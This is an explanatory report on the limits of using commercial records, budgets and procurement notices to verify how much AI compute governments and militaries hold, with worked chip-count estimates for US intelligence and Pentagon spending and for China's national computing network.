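# Limits of Commercial-Record Reconciliation for State-Owned and Military AI Compute

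## What reconciliation compares, and why state ownership breaks it

Reconciliation, in the verification of artificial intelligence (AI), compares independent records of computing resources with the computing work that an owner says its hardware has done. The records are mostly commercial, such as chip sales, company accounts, electricity bills and invoices for rented computers. Someone who suspects a hidden project adds up the computing power that the records imply, subtracts the work the developer has declared, and examines the remainder. Like ordinary auditing, the method depends on different parties with different interests keeping the records. This is usually the case for a private company, but often not for state-owned compute, meaning AI hardware that a government, military, intelligence agency or state enterprise owns, commissions or directs.

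An AI chip is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up most of the computation in a modern AI model. The best-known AI chips come from the American company NVIDIA, whose H100, launched in late 2022, is the usual standard of comparison. Operators install the chips in servers, commonly eight to a server, and house the servers in data centres, which are buildings with heavy electrical supply and cooling. The chips are used for either training or inference. Training produces a model by running a program that processes a large body of data and adjusts the model's numerical settings. This takes weeks or months, often on thousands of chips together. Inference means running the finished model, which takes far less computation per answer, though a model with many users can still keep a large data centre busy.

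Suppose a government says it builds only narrow tools, such as a program that reads radar images. A verifier (another government, an international body, a domestic auditor or an outside researcher) can hardly inspect every model the government has. But narrow models are typically small, while training a leading general-purpose model takes an industrial quantity of computing. So the verifier looks for computing on that scale that no declared work explains. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They concede that excluding smaller uses leaves a gap, since a leading model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous.

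The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes the case for starting from computing power, or "compute". The most advanced models need it in amounts that have roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The hardware is bulky enough to find and easy to count, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms are harder to track because they fit on a disk. Electricity use is also hard to hide, but electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean prying into many activities unrelated to AI, as Baker and colleagues point out.

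The sum cannot show what the missing compute was used for, or whether a tool declared as a radar tool is one. Baker and colleagues treat checking whether declarations are true as a separate task, which requires testing the models, data and code themselves.

### The equation

The basic sum is in chip-hours, one chip-hour being one chip available for one hour:

(chips acquired − chips retired) × hours = chip-hours of declared work + idle chip-hours

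If the left side comes out larger, the difference is the residual, the compute left over after everything declared. Developers tend to describe their work in operations rather than hours, so the verifier has to convert. Baker and colleagues do it with utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a program really achieves:

chip-hours of declared work = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

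Suppose a supplier's sales records show that an ordinary company received 10,400 H100s before the start of a given year, and the company's own accounts show that 400 of them were scrapped or resold, leaving 10,000. A year has 8,760 hours, so the company had 87.6 million chip-hours available. Its electricity bills suggest that the chips were idle for about a tenth of that time, or 8.8 million chip-hours. Its invoices to customers who rent chips and the logs of its own training runs add up to 10^26 operations. An H100 at its peak performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at 16-bit precision, a term explained below. Whether the recorded operations account for all the time the chips were running therefore depends on utilisation, the fraction of peak speed they reached.

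| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours of declared work | Residual (chip-hours) | Residual as chips running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 78.0 million | 0.9 million | about 100 |
| 40% | 70.2 million | 8.7 million | about 990 |
| 50% | 56.1 million | 22.7 million | about 2,600 |

With identical records, the company could have either a negligible discrepancy or enough unexplained compute to fall within the range of thousands of chips that worries Baker and colleagues. The spread from 36 to 50% is small compared with the utilisation they report, which runs from below 1% to around 90% depending on the type of work, the hardware and the programming, with about 50% common in training. Some of the variation is innocent. For example, training programs often recompute an intermediate result because fetching it from memory would be slower, so the chip performs more operations than the model needed.

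A careful verifier assumes high utilisation, since otherwise a developer with unusually efficient code could finish its declared work early and use the spare hours for undeclared work. But under that assumption, an honest developer with inefficient code cannot account for all of its machine time. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping the owner reach it. A military programme would probably not accept such help from a rival state's engineers.

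The company's sum is worth doing because each term comes from someone else. NVIDIA reports its sales to shareholders, the electricity supplier wants to be paid, the auditor could lose its licence, and the customers keep their own copies of the invoices. To hide a thousand chips, the company would have to get several of them to lie too.

Outsiders can estimate total sales without any buyer's help. *Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes how the group uses prices and NVIDIA's remarks on its earnings to convert the company's reported revenue from computing products, $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, into the number of chips of each type. The approach is weaker when the seller and buyer are the same. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for NVIDIA and least confident in those for Trainium, a chip that Amazon designs for its own data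 centres and for which Epoch AI has to rely on indirect evidence. A state that makes chips for its own use is in the same position as Amazon, but with much less press coverage.

### Counting in H100s and in megawatts

Most large owners have several kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that expresses a chip's peak speed at a stated precision as a multiple of one H100's. Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit operations per second. On that measure, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100e. The company above would hold less than 0.1% of that total.

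A chip's rated speed depends on the precision, which is the number of binary digits (bits) it uses for each number. Fewer bits generally mean faster, coarser arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Both figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros. The "dense" figures, without that shortcut, are half as large.

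Unlike the H100, other chips may not run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A hypothetical chip that performs 800 trillion dense operations a second at either precision is worth 0.81 H100e on the 16-bit scale and 0.40 on the 8-bit scale. 100,000 of these chips would therefore count as 81,000 H100e or 40,000. An analyst who mixes the two scales, or compares a sparse figure with a dense one, can create or erase a large residual through arithmetic alone.

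H100e also does not capture everything useful about a chip. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for "agentic inference" (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times.

Power use is another way to estimate a chip count. NVIDIA's datasheet for the DGX H100 server, which holds eight H100s, lists a maximum draw of about 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or roughly 1.3 kW per chip. The chips and their board account for little more than half of this. NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* lists a typical consumption of 5,600 watts for the eight-chip board, or 0.7 kW per chip. The server's ordinary processors, memory, networking and fans use the rest. At 1.3 kW per chip, 100,000 H100s need roughly 130 megawatts (MW), and the example company's 10,000 need 13 MW.

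Cooling and other building loads add to this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts Colossus, a system belonging to the American company xAI, at 200,000 chips and about 300 MW in March 2025. That is 1.5 kW per chip, which is consistent with the conversion used here. But the conversion applies to only one generation of hardware. Pilz and colleagues found that computation per watt in leading systems grew by a factor of 1.34 each year. After three years at that pace, the same 130 MW would support about 240,000 H100e on their 16-bit scale.

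### Known sites and hidden sites

Baker and colleagues distinguish two sources of unexplained compute: undeclared use of a known site, and hidden sites. At a known site, the verifier has counted the chips but can't be sure what they were used for. For example, an owner might declare months of weather simulation but use the chips to train a general-purpose model during that time. A hidden site may be a whole data centre or a closed-off cluster inside a declared one.

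Missing chips and undeclared work on declared chips show up in different parts of the equation. If suppliers delivered 10,000 chips and inspectors find 8,000, the 2,000 missing chips could have supplied 17.5 million chip-hours a year somewhere else, and logs from the declared site can't account for those hours. If all 10,000 are present but the declared work fills only half their hours, searching satellite images for secret buildings is a waste of effort. Baker and colleagues reason that a rational evader takes whichever route has the weaker check, so a verifier's overall chance of detecting evasion is about that of its weaker check. Their exception is an evader who uses both routes a little, staying under the detection threshold on each.

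To detect hidden sites, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for buildings, because the chip supply chain is narrow, secret data centres may be hard to spot, and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. They warn that a determined state could combine clusters of around 5,000 chips, each unremarkable on its own.

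### How state ownership damages the records

Several treaty proposals assume that usable records will exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has domestic authorities compare declared clusters with records of where chips went. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has inspectors check a registry of chips against factory logs, customs papers and purchase data from large users. A domestic authority can check a company this way, but when its own government owns the chips, it is checking its employer. The second proposal allows for international inspectors, who would be independent, but the logs and customs papers they read would still come from that government.

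Sometimes the record does not exist. A ministry that receives chips by allocation from a state factory may never pay an invoice. A base with its own generators gets no electricity bill, and a research unit that works only for its own branch of the military sends no invoices. Greater access to records would not help in these cases, so the verifier has to measure something physical instead.

In other cases the record exists but the verifier cannot see it. American intelligence agencies are the clearest example. Cybersecurity Italia's *Intelligence Usa, 9 miliardi di dollari a NSA e CIA*, citing the New York Times, reports that US government agencies run much of their classified AI on Amazon Web Services. Amazon presumably has hourly records of what it supplied. But the work runs on isolated networks, according to Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, and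 even the White House's $9 billion request for more chips was confidential. States have reasons for this secrecy other than hiding violations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that the location or size of a computing site can itself reveal strategic information, and disclosure laws often exempt national security work for the same reason. A negotiated right to inspect the records could in principle solve this problem.

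Reconciliation is hardest when the verifier can read a record but has no reason to believe it. This can happen when one state controls the chip factory, the purchasing agency, the power company and the audit office. Baker and colleagues base their whole analysis on this situation, in which designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all collude under a coordinated government effort. They note that a verifier then cannot follow the usual practice of trusting at least one of these parties. They rank financial audits as a supplementary check because a government can forge the documents, although forgery is harder where employees can safely report it.

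Besides the risk of forgery, state ownership removes the independence between sources that reconciliation relies on. In the company's case, agreement between sales records and electricity bills is evidence because the seller and the power company had no common reason to lie. When both answer to one ministry, agreement is almost no evidence, because carefully fabricated records would match as well as honest ones. Making the comparison informative again requires evidence from outside the state's control.

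Plausibility checks are also weaker for state-owned compute. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that would look suspicious if it claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulation. The same claim would look routine coming from a government with a weather service, a nuclear laboratory and a code-breaking agency.

### Ownership is a matter of degree

At most sites, at least some records remain available. The table shows what a foreign or independent verifier could expect for five common types of owner. The entries are inferences from who keeps each record, and individual sites will differ.

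| Ownership type | Chip sales | Accounts | Electricity | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud serving an agency | Survive, mixed with civilian purchases | Audited, but the agency's share is not shown separately | Bills exist for the whole site | Invoices exist; classified |
| Government-owned supercomputer | Supplier and contract often public | Public budget lines, unless classified | Often published or easy to estimate | Public for open science, secret for weapons work |
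| State-enterprise data centre | Partial; weaker for domestic chips | Group accounts if the enterprise has listed shares, seldom chip counts | Bills exist, often from another state enterprise | Customer invoices, rarely open to outsiders |
| National network | Scattered among many members | No single set of accounts | Separate bills at each site | Central job records may exist, under state control |
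| Military site with domestic chips | Factory records only, under state control | None published | May generate its own | Secret logs, if any |

For the commercial cloud, the main problem is access to records. Towards the bottom of the table, records are usually missing or untrustworthy, and at a military site with domestic chips a verifier may face all three problems at once.

AI compute in both leading AI powers has several types of owner. The United States has Amazon's classified cloud and public machines such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which Pilz and colleagues list as the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, with 27,648 NVIDIA chips. China has private cloud companies, state telecommunications operators and public supercomputers. Its state-directed national integrated computing network links public, state-enterprise and private data centres into shared capacity. A chip in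 such a network can belong to a private firm, sit in a state enterprise's building and run a ministry's workloads. Developers can also use compute they do not own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the compute that developers use separately from what they own, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction to escape checks that track the hardware. A verifier therefore needs to know who bought each cluster's chips, who houses them and who runs work on them.

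Public figures give only a rough idea of how much hardware falls under each type. Pilz and colleagues found that companies held about 80% of the AI supercomputer performance in their dataset in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. They estimate that the dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world total. They built it from public sources, where secret sites are the least likely to appear. They also classified systems by owner, so an intelligence agency's work on a commercial cloud counts as private.

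## Estimating government compute from budgets and contracts

Governments usually ask for money before they buy computers, so a budget can reveal a computing programme a year or more before there is a building to photograph. Turning the money into chips takes four steps: find the budget line, take out whatever pays for other things, divide by the cost of a chip, and allow for the time before delivery. As a formula:

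chips in service on a given date = (money for AI computing ÷ cost per chip) × share delivered by that date

The United States is the natural test case because it publishes far more about its military spending than China does, but secrecy still affects every step of the estimate.

### Finding the budget line

In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, requested $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). The department's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) splits this into three lines. The largest, known as the "AI Arsenal", is $29.5 billion for equipment for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The other two would give the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's networks, $4.2 billion for equipment and $12.3 billion for operations and maintenance.

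Summaries of the request sometimes blur these distinctions. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the whole $46 billion as a multi-year investment in a "sovereign AI arsenal". An analyst who took that figure as funding for the AI Arsenal alone would start with a number 56% too high, and one who missed the word "multi-year" would assign the full amount to 2027.

The Overview leaves the quantity column blank for the three AI lines, so it can't be used to calculate a unit price for them. By contrast, it lists 1,429 PAC-3 interceptors for the Army at $6.1 billion, or about $4.3 million each. The summary pages of the Department of War's more detailed *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) give no quantity for the AI lines either, and they place the AI Arsenal in a general "Major Equipment" line along with $1 billion for an investment fund.

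Earlier budgets are not much help as a baseline. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that DISA's equipment line had no money in 2025 or 2026. But the Pentagon justifies the new programme by criticising the scattered clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) that it already buys piecemeal. The money for those clusters must have come from other budget lines, and their chips are part of the stock that a verifier wants to count.

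Some budget lines give an amount but no description. The Pentagon is requesting $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and classifies the details. The intelligence agencies disclose less, since Congress sets out their funding in a classified annex and the public sees little more than a total. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and most other national intelligence work, received $71.7 billion in fiscal 2023 and $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024. An extra $9 billion in one year would be almost twice that increase, so outsiders might notice it in the total, but they couldn't tell whether it had been spent on chips or satellites.

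The public knows about the $9 billion request for intelligence-agency chips only because current and former officials described it to the New York Times in May 2026. According to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of that report, the administration was also reprogramming $800 million, or moving money Congress had approved for other purposes, to get computing capacity sooner. The published budget still lists that money under its original purpose, so an analyst who searches for AI lines will miss it, and one who adds the $800 million to the year's total spending will count it twice.

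### Separating hardware from buildings and services

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* quotes a Pentagon official who called the AI Arsenal an investment in "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure". The budget documents give one sum for both the hardened data centres, which will be built at several sites to the standard required for handling highly classified intelligence, and the initial fleet of GPUs and AI supercomputers to go inside them. The Pentagon's overview of the programme does not split the sum between the two. A hardened building presumably costs more than a commercial one, so applying the commercial ratio of chip spending to building spending would probably overestimate the amount spent on chips.

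It is even less certain how much computing hardware the DISA budget lines would fund. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, reports that the operations money would cover overdue maintenance and upgrades to secure rooms, while the equipment money would buy a "wide range of infrastructure" for AI systems. That could mean chips, or transformers and cooling pumps. The wider $46 billion programme includes some computing that contractors own and operate, regional centres inside and outside the continental United States, and containerised computers for troops in the field.

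At an illustrative $50,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the building, the full $46 billion would buy 920,000 chips. Excluding DISA's operations money reduces the estimate to 674,000, and counting only the AI Arsenal reduces it to 590,000. The choice of which budget lines to include can therefore change the estimate by more than a third, even at a fixed price per chip.

Contract announcements also mix goods and services, usually over a longer period. In November 2025 the American computer maker HPE announced a ten-year award with a "life cycle value" of $931 million to modernise DISA's data centres with a "distributed hybrid multi-cloud solution" (HPE, 2025). At $50,000 per chip, that sum would buy about 18,600 chips. The true number could be a small fraction of that, or zero, because the announcement lists no AI chips and much of the money may pay for ordinary servers, software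 and support.

### What $9 billion buys

The intelligence request suits the calculation better because officials tied it to a specific product, NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell superchip. Each superchip combines one CPU with two Blackwell GPUs, so an analyst who mistook the price of a superchip for the price of a GPU would count half as many GPUs.

At the illustrative price of $50,000 per chip, $9 billion buys 180,000 chips. Each Blackwell GPU in these systems performs about 2.5 times as many dense operations per second as an H100, at either 8 or 16 bits, so the total is about 450,000 H100-equivalents. At $100,000 per chip, the total is about 225,000.

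Published prices suggest that $50,000 per GPU is too low if the request must also cover the buildings. In 2024, HSBC analysts estimated the price of NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell rack at about $3 million, or $42,000 per GPU. That price includes the CPUs and the links inside the rack, but not the building, the power supply or the network between racks.

For a complete site, cost per megawatt is an easier starting point. The 72-GPU rack draws about 120 kW, so each chip needs about 2 kW after adding a fifth for cooling and other loads. Amazon's plan to expand its government cloud, announced in November 2025, is the nearest thing to a public price for a classified American data centre. Amazon promised nearly 1.3 gigawatts (GW) of new capacity for up to $50 billion, which is $38 million per megawatt or $77,000 per chip. In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave investors a higher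 figure of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt for a complete AI data centre. That is $100,000 to $120,000 per chip, although he may have had newer and more expensive systems in mind.

| Basis for the price | Cost per chip | Chips for $9 billion | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, with facility | $50,000 | 180,000 | 450,000 |
| Illustrative, doubled | $100,000 | 90,000 | 225,000 |
| HSBC's rack price, no building | $42,000 | 216,000 | 540,000 |
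| Amazon's government expansion | $77,000 | 117,000 | 290,000 |
| Huang's upper figure for a complete site | $120,000 | 75,000 | 190,000 |

Estimates based on the sourced prices differ by a factor of 2.9, mostly because of what else the money has to buy. If Amazon pays for the building, or a suitable one already exists, the rack price is the relevant one. If the agencies have to build from scratch, one of the higher prices is closer. The chip price matters less. Huang told CNBC in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost between $30,000 and $40,000. That $10,000 spread is 13% of the Amazon-based cost. The conversion to H100e matters even less, since Blackwell chips in ordinary eight-chip servers are worth about 2.3 H100e instead of 2.5, a difference of 8%.

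The officials described the $9 billion as intended "in part" for infrastructure that can support Grace Blackwell. No public source gives the size of that share, and the assumption made about it could affect the estimate more than all the other assumptions. The Amazon-based estimate falls from 117,000 chips to 58,000 if the share is half, and to 23,000 if it is a fifth.

Despite this uncertainty, the estimates help answer whether American intelligence agencies could train a large model, since even 23,000 Blackwell chips are far more than the several thousand high-end chips that Baker and colleagues use as their threshold for concern. They are of almost no use for finding a hidden project among declared ones, because the highest and lowest estimates in the table differ by 141,000 chips, enough for dozens of clusters at that threshold.

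The reprogrammed $800 million would buy between 6,700 and 19,000 chips at the sourced prices, and it equals about 1% of the National Intelligence Program's 2024 budget. A government could therefore move an amount too small to show in any published total and still pay for a cluster that a verifier would want to find.

### Requests, orders and deliveries

All of the AI Arsenal money depends on a bill that Congress may never pass. The Pentagon requested about $1.1 trillion through the ordinary annual process and another $350 billion, including all $46 billion for AI infrastructure, through budget reconciliation. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority and is unrelated to the reconciliation of records.

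Congress has been unenthusiastic about the idea. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* reported in May that the House Armed Services Committee's policy bill left out the $350 billion. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved its own spending bill and called the separate route "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Three of the four House and Senate committees had marked up the proposal by 11 August, according to McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft "in preparation for markup" on 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

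The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would move nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into the ordinary budget, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. Of that, $40.6 billion would go to long-term missile contracts, $9.4 billion to the Golden Dome missile-defence programme and $5.7 billion to F-35 fighters. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else, so the amount moved cannot include the full $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal, although it could include some of it.

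The Pentagon is still seeking the money. Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* reports that the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that without the extra bill "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast", and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised before the November midterm elections to keep pressing for the money whatever the result. But an analyst who converted the $29.5 billion into 383,000 chips in April, using the Amazon-based price, would have no grounds for counting any of them in November.

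The $9 billion intelligence request is harder to track. In May it still needed approval from Congress. The annual defence bill pays for the intelligence agencies as well as the military, and the Senate committee's summary gives a single total of nearly $1.1 trillion for both. Congress could approve, cut or refuse the request without changing any line that the public can read.

If the money were approved, an agency would still have to obligate it by signing a contract that commits the government to pay, and the supplier would then have to deliver. Congress passed an earlier reconciliation law in July 2025, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises agencies for having obligated only 50% of that law's defence money almost a year later. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that even with immediate approval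 there would be a significant delay, because classified data centres are physically separate from commercial ones and Amazon cannot quickly convert one into the other.

Suppose Congress approved the $9 billion today, enough to buy 117,000 chips. The agencies order half of the chips at an even rate over the first year, and each chip goes into service a year after it is ordered. No new chips are running at twelve months, and about 58,000 are running at twenty-four. Over the two years, they supply about 256 million chip-hours. An analyst who assumed that all 117,000 chips had been running from the start would get 2.05 billion, eight times as many. The delivery date therefore matters more than the price when estimating chip-hours in a given period.

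A delay also changes how much compute the money buys, because NVIDIA releases a new generation of chips about once a year and later generations usually do more computing per dollar. The H100e estimate for a delayed purchase should therefore rise, even though fewer chips are in service on any early date.

### Classified clouds

Budgets are especially hard to convert into compute estimates when an agency rents its computers. Amazon, for example, buys the chips, puts them in its own secure buildings, and charges the agency to use them. The agency's budget shows a service fee, perhaps under operations, but no hardware purchase.

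At an illustrative rent of $4 per chip-hour, a chip costs about $35,000 a year, so $9 billion would rent about 257,000 chips for one year or 51,000 for five. The number of chips depends on the length of the lease, which the agencies do not publish.

Adding government and company spending can count the same computers twice. Amazon's $50 billion expansion and the White House's $9 billion request could refer partly to the same computers, with Amazon paying to build them and the agencies paying to use them. In that case, the agencies' fees would be part of Amazon's return on its investment. A careful analyst would estimate the number of chips from either the company's spending or the government's, and add the two only with evidence that the agencies were also buying their own hardware.

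Amazon has had much of this business since 2013, when the CIA gave it a cloud contract reportedly worth $600 million. In 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle for a successor called Commercial Cloud Enterprise. Press reports put its potential value at tens of billions of dollars over 15 years, but the CIA does not publish the orders it places with each company.

The Pentagon is more open about its own version. In December 2022 it awarded the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. (The match with the intelligence agencies' request is a coincidence.) The ceiling is the most that the government may spend under the contract, and the four companies received only the right to compete for orders up to that amount. By mid-2024, orders totaled roughly $1 billion. Treating the ceiling as spending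 would have given an estimate about nine times too high, and even the $1 billion covered storage, ordinary computing and software as well as AI.

The companies' invoices for this work are secret. Their public accounts set an upper limit, since Amazon cannot have installed more chips for the CIA than it acquired in total. But Amazon acquires so many for civilian customers that this limit is far too high to be useful.

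### China's budget and its procurement notices

China announces a single figure for national defence spending each March. For 2024 it was 1.67 trillion yuan, or about $235 billion. The government has occasionally divided its spending into broad categories. Its 2019 defence white paper reported that 428.8 billion yuan, or 41% of the 2017 total, went to equipment, a category that included warships, aircraft and computers.

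The announced figure also leaves out spending that other countries would count. In *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (2021), Tian and Su of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) added the paramilitary People's Armed Police, the coast guard, payments to retired soldiers, and extra research and construction. For a study of AI, research spending is the most serious omission, because it could easily include an experimental computing cluster.

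| Estimate | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's announced budget | 2024 | about $235 billion |
| SIPRI | 2024 | $314 billion |
| US Defense Department | 2024 | $330–450 billion |
| Eaglen, American Enterprise Institute | 2022 | $711 billion |

These estimates differ partly in what they include and partly in how they convert yuan into dollars. Eaglen (2024), in *Keeping Up with the Pacing Threat*, raised the total to reflect lower Chinese wages and prices. This adjustment makes sense for soldiers' pay, since a dollar hires more soldiers in China than in the United States. But it would badly overstate how many NVIDIA chips China's military could buy, because a Chinese buyer pays at least the world price for them, and more if they are smuggled.

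None of the estimates yields a chip count. The US Defense Department's estimate alone spans $120 billion, more than 13 times the American intelligence agencies' chip request. A Chinese programme the size of that request could exist without changing the estimate. Much of China's state-owned compute would not appear in a defence budget anyway, because local governments and state telecommunications companies pay for it.

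Researchers have learned more by reading what individual units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) want to buy. These units post tenders online, often with technical specifications, and sometimes name the winner and the price afterwards. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched about 66,000 such records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. They estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

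That sum covers systems such as drones and software for analysing intelligence, so it cannot go directly into the chip formula. *Silicon Twist* (2022), by Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu of CSET, looked specifically for chips and identified 97 AI chips in 24 contracts. American companies had designed nearly all of them, but intermediaries had supplied them, which made it difficult for the designers or the US government to see who the final user was. In January 2024, Reuters found purchases on a similar scale. A PLA unit in Wuxi had sought three NVIDIA A100s, an older AI chip, and later a single H100.

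The PLA may have had more chips than the 97 found in public notices, because the notices leave out secret purchases and any computing that a unit borrows from a university or rents from a state company. A unit also has less reason to keep small laboratory orders out of the notices than a contract for a military data centre, which is more sensitive. The notices are most useful as evidence of which chips the PLA wants and which firms supply them. They can also disprove a denial, since one genuine contract for three NVIDIA chips would refute a government's claim that its military had none.

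This evidence has become harder to get. In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had restricted foreign access to several kinds of database, including procurement documents and company registrations, partly in response to reports by CSET and other American think tanks. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of CSET still collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). But comparing one year with the next has become difficult, because a drop in notices for large servers might mean that the PLA was buying fewer or that it had stopped announcing purchases where foreigners could see them.

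### How the CIA priced the Soviet military

During the Cold War, the CIA had to estimate Soviet military spending without a believable budget. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union announced defence spending of about 17 billion roubles a year, a figure hardly any Western analyst accepted. The CIA instead used satellite photographs and other intelligence to count missiles, submarines, tanks and troops, estimated what each would cost to build and operate, and added up the results. It calculated the total in dollars, to show what the same forces would cost the United States, and in roubles, to show the burden on the Soviet economy.

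In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending in roubles. *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles, 1970–1975* put 1975 spending at 50–55 billion roubles, about three times the official budget. The agency's estimate of defence's share of Soviet national output rose from 6–8% to 11–13%.

The CIA's analysts had assumed that Soviet arms factories were more efficient than they were, and new intelligence showed that weapons cost far more roubles to make. The count of forces hardly changed, and the dollar estimate was much less affected because it used American prices. This suggests that the agency's counts were more reliable than its rouble prices. Specialists at the agency had worked on the problem for two decades, but their rouble estimate was still wrong by a factor of two until evidence from outside their model corrected it.

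The CIA estimated spending from a count of weapons, so its mistake about prices did not affect the count. Estimating compute from a budget works in the opposite direction, so a mistake about prices makes the number of chips wrong. If the Amazon-based price were wrong by the same factor of two, the estimate of 117,000 chips for $9 billion would become 58,500 or 234,000. An error of that size is quite possible for a military that buys domestic chips from a state factory, because the ministry may set whatever price it chooses.

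A verifier who copied the CIA and counted the hardware first would have more difficulty with AI chips, because they sit in racks indoors. The agency's counts of submarines and missile silos were good because these are large and stand outdoors. It had much less confidence in its estimates for military research, which was similarly hard to observe because there was little to photograph apart from the buildings.

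## Checking the published capacity of a national computing network

The Chinese government discloses little about its spending on AI chips, but several times a year it publishes the country's total AI computing capacity. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) put the total at 1,882 exaflops. One exaflops is 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, roughly the peak speed of 1,000 H100s doing dense 16-bit arithmetic. A reliable total would let a verifier start from the hardware instead of budgets and prices, but the verifier would still have to know what the ministry counted and who was using that capacity.

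### How the network fits together

China's national integrated computing network grew out of "East Data, West Compute", a programme begun in 2022. Much of the demand for computing comes from the east coast, while land and electricity are cheaper in the west. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) lists eight hubs. Four serve the urban regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu-Chongqing, and the others are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. By March 2026 the eight hubs held more than 80% of national AI capacity, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

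The sites have several owners, but the ministry's total does not break capacity down by owner. The three state telecom operators have their own data centres and much of the fibre between cities, and private companies such as Alibaba run their own data centres. Some city governments share ownership or operation with their suppliers. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), by CAICT, a think tank under the ministry, describes Shanghai, Guangzhou, Jinan, Wuhan and Shenzhen developing AI computing centres jointly with companies such as Huawei, SenseTime and Inspur.

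The funding is equally mixed. The 2023 plan encourages state investment funds, local subsidies, loan guarantees, infrastructure trusts and green bonds. It also invites "social capital", which, as the plan's English translator notes, includes investment by state enterprises and state banks. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for the industry and has a separate 3 billion yuan fund, according to Lian (2026). Of the annual amount, 50 million yuan pays for "compute vouchers", which reduce a customer's bill. Jiujiang, a smaller city in Jiangxi, subsidises both computing and electricity, and Zhang and Xu (2026) report that its 2 billion yuan fund has paid for power infrastructure as well as computing. An analyst who tried to estimate chip numbers from these funds would have the same difficulty as with the Pentagon's budget lines.

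The 2023 plan calls for common identifiers for computing resources and common logins for users, so that software can find a free machine in another city, check that the customer may use it, and send the job there. More than 70 high-capacity fibre routes carry the data, and officials want to add "computing power banks" and "computing power supermarkets", according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026) reports that one national platform had issued 11.98 million identifiers and gathered 362 exaflops of capacity by September 2026.

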